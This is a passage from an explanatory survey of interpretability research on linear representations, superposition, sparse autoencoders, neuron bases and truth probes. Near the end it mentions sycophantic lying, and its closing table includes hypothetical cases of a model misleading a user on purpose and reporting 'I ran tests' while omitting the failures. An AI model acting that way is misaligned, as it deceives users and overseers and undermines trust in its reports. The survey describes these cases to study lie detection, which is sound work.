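A linear map is a looser structure than a concept direction because it can shift different subjects in different directions. The relation between countries and their capitals can therefore be linear in this sense without having a single direction. Hernandez and colleagues also tried adding the same offset to every subject, as in word analogies, but this matched the model less well than a linear map did.

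Hernandez and colleagues also tested the maps causally. They inverted each map to find the change in a subject's activation that should make the model give a different answer, for example "guitar" for "Miles Davis". These edits tended to succeed more often for relations whose map matched the model better, with a correlation of 0.84.

Some maps may have been poor because eight examples were too few to find the linear structure. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on many more examples per relation, using activations at the subject to predict the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. On facts from Wikipedia that the models could recall, the probes ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer.

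### Does frequency explain the difference?

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, proposed that models come to represent facts linearly when those facts appear often in the training data. They studied GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data and copies of the model saved during training. They counted how often each fact's subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, across about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's data.

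The average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together correlated at 0.82 with the success rate of edits like the Miles Davis one. The correlations for subjects and objects counted separately were 0.66 and 0.59. Success rates averaged above 90% once the count of joint appearances passed a threshold of about 1,000 in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. Relations that passed it early in training already had good linear maps, so total training time probably doesn't explain this. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and their edits had a success rate of 44%, although OLMo 7B answered 84% of the questions about them correctly.

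None of this shows that frequency causes linearity, because Merullo and colleagues did not train a model on altered data. The model also tends to be more accurate on frequent facts, and few-shot accuracy had a correlation of 0.74 with the success of edits.

The link looks weaker in a newer model. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B. The original contrast remained, as the linear map matched the model for 88% of capitals and 5% of chief executives. But the correlation between co-occurrence and map quality was only 0.46. The comparison with Merullo and colleagues is loose because Rohweder and colleagues correlated ranks, counted whole documents and scored maps by agreement with the model instead of by edits.

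They found a better predictor that doesn't use the relation. They gave the model prompts such as "France is known for", estimated a linear map from the subject to the output, and checked how highly this map ranked the answer to the original question. That ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the quality of the maps for the relations themselves. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a relation is linear largely when the subject alone already makes the answer prominent. Frequency could be one reason why it does, so the two explanations are compatible. The new evidence is also only correlational, and the correlation was weaker in the other six models, between 0.43 and 0.69.

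This whole line of work scores only the first token of each answer, which can make a map look more accurate than it is. For 54 of 91 people, OLMo 3's answer to where they studied began with "University", so a map that always produced that word would look right for most of them. Rohweder and colleagues also found that the maps for two relations about years appeared perfect because both the map and the model were producing a space before the digits. After correction, the maps scored 74% and 79%.

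### Lines and circles from the same statistics

Gender can be described with a yes-or-no attribute, but months and places vary along a scale or around a cycle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that how often two months appear together in Wikipedia depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January and March appear together about as often as May and July.

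Four seasons are enough to show the consequence. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), for winter, spring, summer and autumn, have exactly these dot products, and they lie on a circle. No arrangement along a single line could work, because two non-zero numbers cannot have a product of zero. For the twelve months, the theory gives month $i$ the coordinates

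$$a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\;\dots$$

up to a common factor. The sizes $a_1, a_2, \dots$ shrink as the waves get faster, so a plot of the two largest components shows a circle.

Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. A weighted sum of several waves can still approximate a straight line, which is why a linear probe can recover a date or a latitude from points on a curved shape. Karkada and colleagues prove that the error falls as the probe uses more waves.

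Parallel differences fit the same scheme. In the simplest case of the attribute model, co-occurrence stays the same if every masculine word swaps with its feminine counterpart. With only two positions, the wave alternates between +1 and −1, which are two points on a line. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to a much wider class of symmetries and derives a spherical arrangement of celestial objects that researchers had found in language models.

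Karkada and colleagues tested the theory by removing all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because words like "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons. Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, but adding number words was not.

The proofs apply to word vectors. The predicted shapes also match activations in large language models, but no theorem shows that they should. Word statistics alone also don't account for the effect of context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues add that their theory doesn't yet explain hierarchies such as animal and mammal.

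### Final-layer theorems and middle-layer findings

Jiang and colleagues' theorems concern the final activation, because that is the only place where a dot product directly sets a token's probability. Middle-layer activations pass through more non-linear layers first, so the theorems don't require them to have linear structure. But probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, so the theorems don't explain the clearest linear structure.

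Part of the late decline may occur because late layers replace facts about the subject with whatever is needed to predict the next token. In GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues' map from athletes to sports worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then deteriorated sharply. In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the token after "Messi" is "plays", and predicting it doesn't require "football". When Hernandez and colleagues shortened the prompts so that the sport came straight after the name, the map kept improving in the later layers, which supports this explanation. A linear probe can therefore fail in the late layers because the information is gone, even if nothing has become non-linear.

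That explains the decline but not the linear structure in the middle layers. One possible explanation is that linear structure makes concepts easier for later layers to use. Attention and feed-forward networks both begin by taking weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, so a later layer can read a concept stored along a direction in one step. A concept stored nonlinearly would need extra computation first. Lee and colleagues trace the idea that networks favour information that takes little computation to retrieve to Henighan and Olah (2023), and consider it largely speculative. They also cite Skean and colleagues (2025), who explain why middle layers often give better representations in general, but not why these should be linear.

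Ravfogel and colleagues came closest to a direct test by training a one-layer transformer to memorise random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, the transformer needed 128 dimensions to memorise the facts when it could learn the subjects' vectors, and 512 when those vectors stayed random. A linear map for each relation recovered the answers almost perfectly from the learned vectors. The facts were random and equally common, so neither shared attributes nor differences in frequency can explain this.

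Ravfogel and colleagues then froze the rest of the network, invented new facts, and calculated subject vectors that stored the new answers in the same linear form. The network answered many of the new questions without further training. Its feed-forward part had learned to select the answer for whichever relation the question named, instead of memorising the facts. Linear storage therefore saved space and made the selection simple.

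In tests on five pretrained language models, probes read answers most easily between 50% and 80% of the way through the layers, which is consistent with the models gradually building up facts about the subject. But the tests measured only whether a probe could read the answers, not whether later layers used them. Convenience is also a weaker reason to expect single directions than to expect linear readout in general, because a layer can read a month's position on a circle with two weighted sums, which takes little more computation than the one sum it needs to read gender.

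## How can a model hold more concepts than dimensions?

In Llama 3.1 8B, each activation in the residual stream is a list of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions can be perpendicular to one another in that space, but the model can presumably tell apart far more than 4,096 people, places, idioms and programming errors. If each has its own direction, some of those directions can't be perpendicular to each other. Superposition means storing more concepts than dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions.

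### Five concepts in a plane

A two-dimensional plane can represent five concepts, such as tea, chess, rain, Paris and anger, with vectors of length 1 spaced 72° apart in that order. A text about tea alone has the tea vector as its activation. If we use the same five vectors as probes, the tea probe reads 1, the chess and anger probes read 0.31, and the rain and Paris probes read −0.81. A rule that ignores every reading below 0.5 correctly detects tea and none of the other four concepts.

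The rule fails for a text about tea and rain, whose vectors are 144° apart. They largely cancel, and their sum points exactly in the chess direction. The reading for chess is 0.62, while the readings for tea and rain are only 0.19 each. One concept's contribution to another's reading is called *interference*. A plane can hold five concepts only if texts rarely contain two of them at once.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements. They trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values into a shorter list of numbers, in one case 400 features into 30 numbers, and then rebuild the original. When many features were active at once, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, in regular shapes such as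 triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The paper describes the switch between the two behaviours as an abrupt "phase change". Elhage and colleagues had designed the task so that compression would help, and they warned that it was very unclear which results would carry over to real networks.

### Counting the directions

High-dimensional spaces have much more room than a plane. Garg and colleagues consider vectors whose $d$ coordinates are each $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$ at random. The chance that a given pair has a cosine beyond $\pm\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs among $m$ vectors, so the chance that any pair at all goes beyond $\pm\mu$ is below $m^2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. As long as

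$$m\le e^{d\mu^2/4},$$

this is less than 1, and some set of $m$ vectors must keep every cosine within the limit. In 4,096 dimensions, a limit of 0.1 leaves room for about 28,000 directions, and a limit of 0.2 for more than $10^{17}$.

The real constraint is interference, because the small overlaps add up when a text contains many concepts. Garg and colleagues therefore ask how many dimensions a model needs if at most $k$ of its $m$ concepts are active in any one text and a linear probe has to read each concept's value to within $\varepsilon$. For a guarantee, they let each concept's probe equal its representation vector $a_i$, with length 1, and let the values $z_i$ range from −1 to 1. The probe for concept $i$ then reads

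$$a_i\cdot f=z_i+\sum_{j\ne i}z_j\,(a_i\cdot a_j).$$

The sum is the interference. At most $k$ of its terms are non-zero and each is smaller than $\mu$, so the error is below $k\mu$. To keep it below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to limit every overlap to $\varepsilon/k$. With ten active concepts and a tolerance of 0.1, that limit is 0.01. Substituting $\mu=\varepsilon/k$ into the earlier condition and solving for $d$ gives

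$$d=\frac{4k^2\ln m}{\varepsilon^2},$$

which for these values is $40{,}000\ln m$. A million concepts need about 550,000 dimensions, and a billion need only half as many again. The number of active concepts matters much more. Doubling $k$ to 20 halves the permitted overlap to 0.005 and quadruples the dimensions, to 2.2 million. At that point the guarantee is useless, since a million dimensions would be enough to give every concept a perpendicular direction of its own.

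A cleverer arrangement of vectors could not do much better. Garg and colleagues prove that linear reading requires at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk$ dimensions, even if probes and representation vectors differ. Their proof starts from a theorem by Noga Alon, which implies that if $d$ is too small, every sufficiently large group of concepts includes a pair in which one concept's probe responds to the other by more than $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem about networks then shows that such pairs must be so common that some probe responds this strongly to $2k$ other concepts. At least $k$ of those shift its reading in the same direction, so a text containing just $k$ such concepts shifts the reading by more than $\varepsilon$. The same limit applies to probes that only have to tell "present" from "absent", and to probes with an offset and a non-linear step like a neuron's.

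A classical result from compressed sensing shows that a decoder not limited to linear probes needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. The decoder searches for the concept values that reproduce the activation exactly and have the smallest total magnitude. The table compares the two formulas for a million concepts. Both omit constant factors, so only the growth from row to row is meaningful.

| Active concepts, $k$ | Non-linear decoding, $k\ln(m/k)$ | Linear decoding, $k^2\ln m$ |
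|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 1,382 |
| 20 | 216 | 5,526 |

The search takes many steps, whereas a layer can apply a linear probe in one. On this account, a model uses extra dimensions so that concepts are easier to read.

A model with 4,096 dimensions may be able to hold a million concepts, because the figure of 550,000 guarantees accuracy for every possible set of ten concepts, including sets whose overlaps all add up. In most texts the overlaps partly cancel. With random vectors and ten concepts active at strength 1, the interference on a typical probe is about $\sqrt{10}/64$, or 0.05. Among a million probes for absent concepts, the largest stray reading would usually be about 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 would sort present from absent concepts correctly in almost every text. This calculation assumes that concepts which appear together don't overlap systematically, but related concepts may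 well do so, as Kozlowski and Boutyline found for beautiful and soft.

Having room to store concepts also doesn't guarantee that a model can use them. A layer with 14,336 neurons applies roughly that many probes, so it cannot read out a million concepts individually. Garg and colleagues take this as a sign that layers do more than extract individual features.

### A dictionary without labels

If a model uses superposition, its concept directions don't line up with the coordinates, and nobody has a list of the concepts to look for. Sparse autoencoders search for the directions without labels by learning a dictionary of vectors. For each dictionary entry, the *encoder* takes the dot product of the activation with that entry's weights, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero. The *decoder* multiplies each remaining value by that entry's vector and adds up the results. Training adjusts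 the encoder and decoder over millions of activations until the sum is close to the original activation.

Without a further restriction, the network could use thousands of entries at once and reveal nothing. Some versions therefore keep only the largest few values, while others add a *sparsity penalty* proportional to the total of the values. In the earlier example, the vectors for cat, happy and rain were (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the activation (5, 3) could be cat 2 plus happy 3, or cat 5 plus rain 3. With every vector rescaled to length 1, the values total 6.2 in the first case and 8 in the second, so the penalty makes training favour cat and happy. The penalty builds in an assumption about how the model stores concepts, and it gives the wrong answer here if the text was about a cat in the rain.

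Each entry therefore has its own probe and representation vectors, but no name. A person or another language model reads the texts on which the entry is most active and proposes a name, though some entries can't be described briefly.

### What the dictionaries miss

Sparse autoencoders don't reproduce activations perfectly, and what they lose affects the model's predictions. When Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. The missing part may include rare concepts that a larger dictionary would catch, or structure that no sparse sum of directions describes, and we can't distinguish the two from the error alone.

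Comparisons with simple probes have also been disappointing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on dictionary entries with ordinary methods applied directly to activations. The tests used conditions in which a good dictionary ought to help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. The entries sometimes did better on individual datasets but gave no consistent advantage. These tests covered only concepts that someone had already labelled, so a dictionary that failed them could still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label. Anthropic researchers report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that this is difficult in practice too, because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of entry activations, many of them about syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety.

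The entries also change with dictionary size. An entry in a small dictionary may *split* into several narrower entries in a larger one. In a related problem, *absorption*, a general entry remains but stops responding to some of its examples, because narrower entries have taken over part of its direction. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) followed an entry for words that start with "a" through dictionaries of different sizes. The table gives the share of words on which the general entry was active.

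| Entries in dictionary | "ah-" words | "ab-" words | "ap-" words | "as-" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

When the dictionary had 2,048 entries, someone who used the general "a" entry to detect words starting with "a" would miss most words in three of the four groups. The dictionary had separate entries for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-", and each of their vectors included a good deal of the general "a" direction. A merged entry like this can describe "abandon" with one active entry, instead of the two needed for "a" plus "ab".

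In the largest dictionary, the general entry works again, alongside narrow entries for all four groups. Peng and colleagues found that the dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active entries per text as the largest. Much of the splitting may therefore come from overly strict sparsity settings rather than from the model itself.

### When is a dictionary unique?

A more basic worry is that many dictionaries might describe the same activations equally well, in which case calling any one of them the model's own set of concepts would be arbitrary. Even sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights learn partly different entries.

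Peng and colleagues prove that under certain conditions there is only one efficient dictionary. Every activation must be exactly a sum of at most $K$ vectors from a true dictionary of $M$ vectors, the texts must cover every combination of $K$ features richly enough, and no small group of vectors may nearly cancel out. Under these conditions, no other dictionary of this kind can describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active vectors. Any such dictionary with fewer than $M$ vectors needs at least $2K$ active vectors for some text. A dictionary with the same $M$ and $K$ must be the true one, apart from the order of its vectors.

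By analogy, someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day would save effort on most days by having a single word for "tree-beside-pavement". But to describe a lone tree, they would need a second word meaning "without the pavement", and would be no better off than with separate words for trees and pavements.

Real sparse autoencoders are too small and too inaccurate for that theorem to apply. A second theorem covers dictionaries with fewer than $M$ entries that only approximate the activations. If they have the right sparsity and come close enough to the best possible accuracy, they still recover the most common features. But if the $i$-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the theorem guarantees only on the order of $\sqrt m$ features for a dictionary of $m$ entries. With 131,072 entries, that is about 360, up to a constant. In simulations, Peng and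 colleagues recovered a much larger share.

The theory makes predictions that can fail, and they tested several on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector:

- Features in small dictionaries should reappear in all larger ones. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in each of five larger dictionaries.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share entries. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that looks for the directions of greatest variation.

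These results are evidence against the view that dictionary entries are mostly accidents of training, but weaker evidence that the entries are the units the model computes with. The tests measured only whether entries recur, and any method that looks for common sparse patterns might keep finding the same popular topics in 90 million texts, whether or not the model uses them. When Peng and colleagues analysed splitting, they also treated the entries of the largest dictionary as stand-ins for the true features, which assumes part of what the theory is meant to establish. They suggest testing residual streams next. The theorems cannot show whether the entries are the model's own units, because they assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed vectors.

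### The neurons might be a dictionary already

The neurons in a model's feed-forward networks are themselves a candidate for a dictionary. Each neuron reads the residual stream with fixed weights and passes the result through a non-linear function. It then multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). So a neuron, like an entry in a sparse autoencoder, has weights to detect something and a vector to write.

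Researchers turned away from neurons because so many looked *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition is one possible explanation. Another, which *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, is that concepts could have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. For example, if two neurons represent two concepts along (1, 1) and (1, −1), each neuron responds to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts.

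In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately and calls them poles. In the open model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. Some apparently unrelated jobs are linked by how the neuron developed during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

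The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against relying on it too heavily. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to sea voyages and steam engines. Whether it has a single function depends on how much weight we give the weak activations and how broadly we define a function. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The tools, models and criteria have all changed since then, so we can't measure progress by comparing the two figures directly.

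In the companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many specialised feed-forward networks, or experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which a language model used to tell text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. However, random text is an easy comparison, and they accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

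inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A large count doesn't show that any neuron has several meanings. It does mean that reading a large model neuron by neuron could be laborious even if every neuron is easy to understand.

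Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to both prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and prompts about the author of a Gospel. It would look clearly polysemantic if judged only by the prompts that activate it. The study found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

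That figure and Cammarata's measure different things. A neuron that added information about chess in some texts and about tax law in others, but never both together, would have two unrelated functions and still pass the 1% test. Conversely, a neuron like the "John" one can have a single, consistent effect even when the texts that activate it look disorderly.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits, the sets of components that together produce an output. They found neurons to be as sparse a basis for circuits as the dictionary entries learned by sparse autoencoders. This weakens one argument for training a dictionary, since the neurons are already part of the model.

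### Clean neurons, crowded stream

None of these results rules out superposition in the residual stream, where most probes and steering vectors operate. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, about 459,000 in total, which all write to the same 4,096 dimensions. Even if each neuron wrote a single clear concept, the stream could avoid superposition only if the neurons wrote at most 4,096 different concepts, an average of at least 112 neurons per concept. In a smaller example, three neurons that write cat, happy and rain along (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) each write one concept, but together they put three concepts into two dimensions.

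We should even expect orderly neurons if superposition works well. In the calculation with a million concepts, interference produced readings of about 0.25 or less, while concepts that were present gave readings near 1. A neuron that responds only above a threshold between those values would ignore the interference and look orderly, even though the activation space it reads from holds more concepts than dimensions.

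Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, predicts that models close to full capacity will have superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of the MLP (the feed-forward network). Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition in both places would create too much noise. Correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than the extra superposition saved. This argument is mostly about efficiency, and nobody has yet counted the concepts in a large model's residual stream.

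If the stream is crowded, the connections between neurons are hard to interpret even when the neurons themselves are easy to interpret. The strength of the direct connection between two neurons is the dot product of the vector the earlier one writes and the weights the later one reads with. In a crowded stream, this number is often nonzero for unrelated neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and point out that even a perfect set of features would have them. Anthropic researchers had earlier seen a possible sign of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many connections between dictionary entries went unused across millions of tokens because the two entries were never active together. Someone reading only the weights could not tell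 those connections from the ones that matter.

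## What does a linear probe tell us?

Researchers can train a linear probe to detect a concept when they have labelled examples of it. They use sparse autoencoders for the harder case of finding concepts that nobody has labelled. Linear probes often classify new examples with over 95% accuracy, but it can be hard to work out what they are detecting. Truth is the most useful example, because researchers have tested probes for it in many ways and a reliable lie detector would be valuable for safety.

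### Building a probe

To build a truth probe, researchers can start with pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia", which differ in truth and little else. They then run the model on each statement and record the activation at a chosen layer and token. They often choose the full stop at the end, because its activation can contain information from the whole sentence.

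Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran an experiment on Llama 2 to choose which activations to probe. They gave the model a prompt that ended with a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked it to answer true or false. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a prompt about Toronto, which is in Canada. In some layers, replacing activations at the end of the statement, including the full stop, moved the model's answer towards "true". For the 13-billion-parameter model, they trained their probes on the activation at the full stop in layer 15, the last of these layers.

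Next, logistic regression adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Difference in means needs no fitting. Marks and Tegmark point out that the two methods can give different vectors. In the earlier example, cat had the representation vector (1, 0) and the probe vector (1, −1). If texts with and without cats are equally happy on average, the difference in means points along (1, 0). But if happiness varies widely within each group, logistic regression tends towards (1, −1), which gives a score that happiness does not affect. With enough data and equal covariances in the two groups, logistic regression finds the direction given by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the activations' within-group covariance matrix.

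A probe also needs a threshold, and it flags any example that scores above it. Raising the threshold lowers the *false-alarm rate*, the share of negative examples that the probe flags, but also lowers the *detection rate*, the share of positive examples that it flags. The AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so it is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a probe that scores every negative example above every positive one.

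Finally, the probe needs a test on examples that were not used to fit it. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes with 4,096 weights on 1,116 statements about cities. With so many more weights than examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. The layer and threshold must also be chosen without using the test examples, or the test score will be too high.

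### What else could the probe be reading?

A high score on new statements about cities still doesn't show that the probe detects truth. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth had a 0.85 correlation with the log probability that Llama 2 70B gave to the text. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also likely text, and it pairs two names that often appear together. A probe for either of the other properties would also score well.

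One remedy is to test the probe on data where the properties don't occur together. "The city of Paris is not in France" contains the same two names but is false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 in negated city statements and −0.89 in negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also built datasets of number comparisons and of statements joined by "and" or "or", and used messier collections of claims from other researchers. To test for probability directly, they made a dataset of text that states no facts and ends in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely token.

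Probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish statements in the 13B and 70B models when the training data included both "larger" and "smaller". Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tended to be less probable than false ones, so probability can't explain the main result. But every statement was simple and uncontroversial, so Marks and Tegmark could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

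A probe can also score well by memorising items. In a control task, researchers keep the activations but give each item an arbitrary label, such as heads or tails for each city, and use the same cities in training and testing. If a probe can learn these labels about as well as the real ones, its score on the real labels may come from memorising the cities. Nourji's related task of reversing the letters of politicians' names, described earlier, showed how much of a political signal came from the name alone.

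Researchers should also compare a probe with simpler methods that don't use activations. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that in every model it tested above 410 million parameters, the confidence the model assigned to its output was at least as good as a probe at detecting hallucinations. But only the probe could give a warning before the model wrote anything.

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To test this, Marks and Tegmark gave the model Spanish statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a new statement for it to label. They added each probe's direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. The table shows the effect in Llama 2 13B, as a percentage of the original gap between the model's answers on true and false statements. At 100%, the model labels false statements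 "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or labels true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

| Training data | Logistic regression, false to true | Logistic regression, true to false | Difference in means, false to true | Difference in means, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 13% | 19% | 77% | 90% |
| Cities and negations | 33% | 52% | 85% | 97% |
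| Larger and smaller | 7% | 13% | 26% | 53% |
| Likely and unlikely text | 5% | 8% | 70% | 54% |

The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but difference in means changed the answers far more. We would expect this if difference in means estimates the representation vector, which is the right one to add. The gap in their effect on the answers was much smaller in the 70B model.

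The last row weakens the causal evidence. A direction for likely text moved false statements 70% of the way to "TRUE", although it made a poor truth probe overall. Truth and probability correlated at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, so the intervention could hardly distinguish them. The intervention shows that the model uses something closely related to truth in this task, but the transfer tests give better evidence that it is not just probability.

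### One truth direction or several?

Marks and Tegmark found that larger models had more general truth directions. In Llama 2 13B, true and false statements using "larger" separated in the opposite direction from those using "smaller", while in the 70B model the two directions pointed the same way. This suggested that truth might become a single direction as models grow, but later studies found more complicated results.

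Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and three other models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. From layer 4 of the Llama model onward, probes trained on city statements were nearly perfect on new ones. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they consistently ranked false statements above true ones. They ranked both kinds correctly only from the middle layers onward.

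Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained such failures with two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a statement contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two depends on the layer. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, and the general direction dominated in later layers. Researchers who study only one layer can therefore mistake an intermediate stage of the computation for the way the model represents truth.

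Probes trained on easier statements also did poorly on harder ones. One set of harder statements had the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on similar statements about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on this set, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city statements. Probes trained on one-step sums also did poorly on sums with two or three steps. Some of these poor results may be because the model could not answer the questions, which Poulis and colleagues did not check. The harder statements were also longer, which may have contributed.

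The direction changed even when Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts. The new probe was almost perpendicular to the old one. A cosine near zero is weak evidence by itself, as the earlier sections explained, but the old probes also became much less accurate on the new prompts at some layers.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have both general and specific truth directions. They wrote statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical claims. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying, including sycophantic lying, where the model changed its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets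 together did well on all of them.

They conclude that a general direction exists even when probes trained on one domain fail to find it. This holds for directions that a probe can use to read truth, but it is less clear for directions that the model itself uses. Suppose a model represents truth about science along (1, 0) and truth about fiction along (0, 1), with no shared direction. A probe trained only on science would be (1, 0) and would fail on fiction. A probe trained on both could be (1, 1), which reads truth perfectly in either domain, but only by adding two separate signals.

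To look for domain-specific directions, Ying and colleagues removed the general ones from the activations and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes still worked in their own domain but were near chance elsewhere, so some information about truth is domain-specific. They then added each kind of direction to activations in Llama 3.1 8B while it answered factual questions. The specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general one lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small, and using factual questions favoured directions from factual datasets. Still, the result fits the researchers' suggestion that the general direction could be a mixture that is good for detecting truth but poor for changing the model's answers.

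They also explain which probes transfer. The ordinary cosine between two probes predicted transfer only moderately, with an $R^2$ of 0.56, the share of the variation that it accounts for. A cosine that takes into account the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data raised this to 0.98:

$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. Unlike the ordinary cosine, it stays the same under every invertible change of coordinates. It makes sense that it predicts transfer, since a probe whose readings match those of an accurate probe must be fairly accurate too. But calculating it requires a probe for the new domain, so it cannot be used to predict how a probe will do on a kind of lie that nobody has labelled.

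### Truth, belief and intention

A truth probe could be useful for spotting mistakes, but a lie detector needs something else. A statement can be false, the model can believe it to be false, and the model can intend to mislead someone, and these don't always go together. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, or asks whether it has tested some code:

| What happens | Is the statement true? | Does the model believe it? | Does the model intend to mislead? |
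|---|---|---|---|
| It answers "Sydney" because it learned the wrong fact | No | Yes | No |
| It answers "Sydney" while playing an ignorant character, as the user asked | No | No | No |
| It answers "Sydney" to make the user lose a bet | No | No | Yes |
| It replies "I ran tests", omitting that most of them failed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

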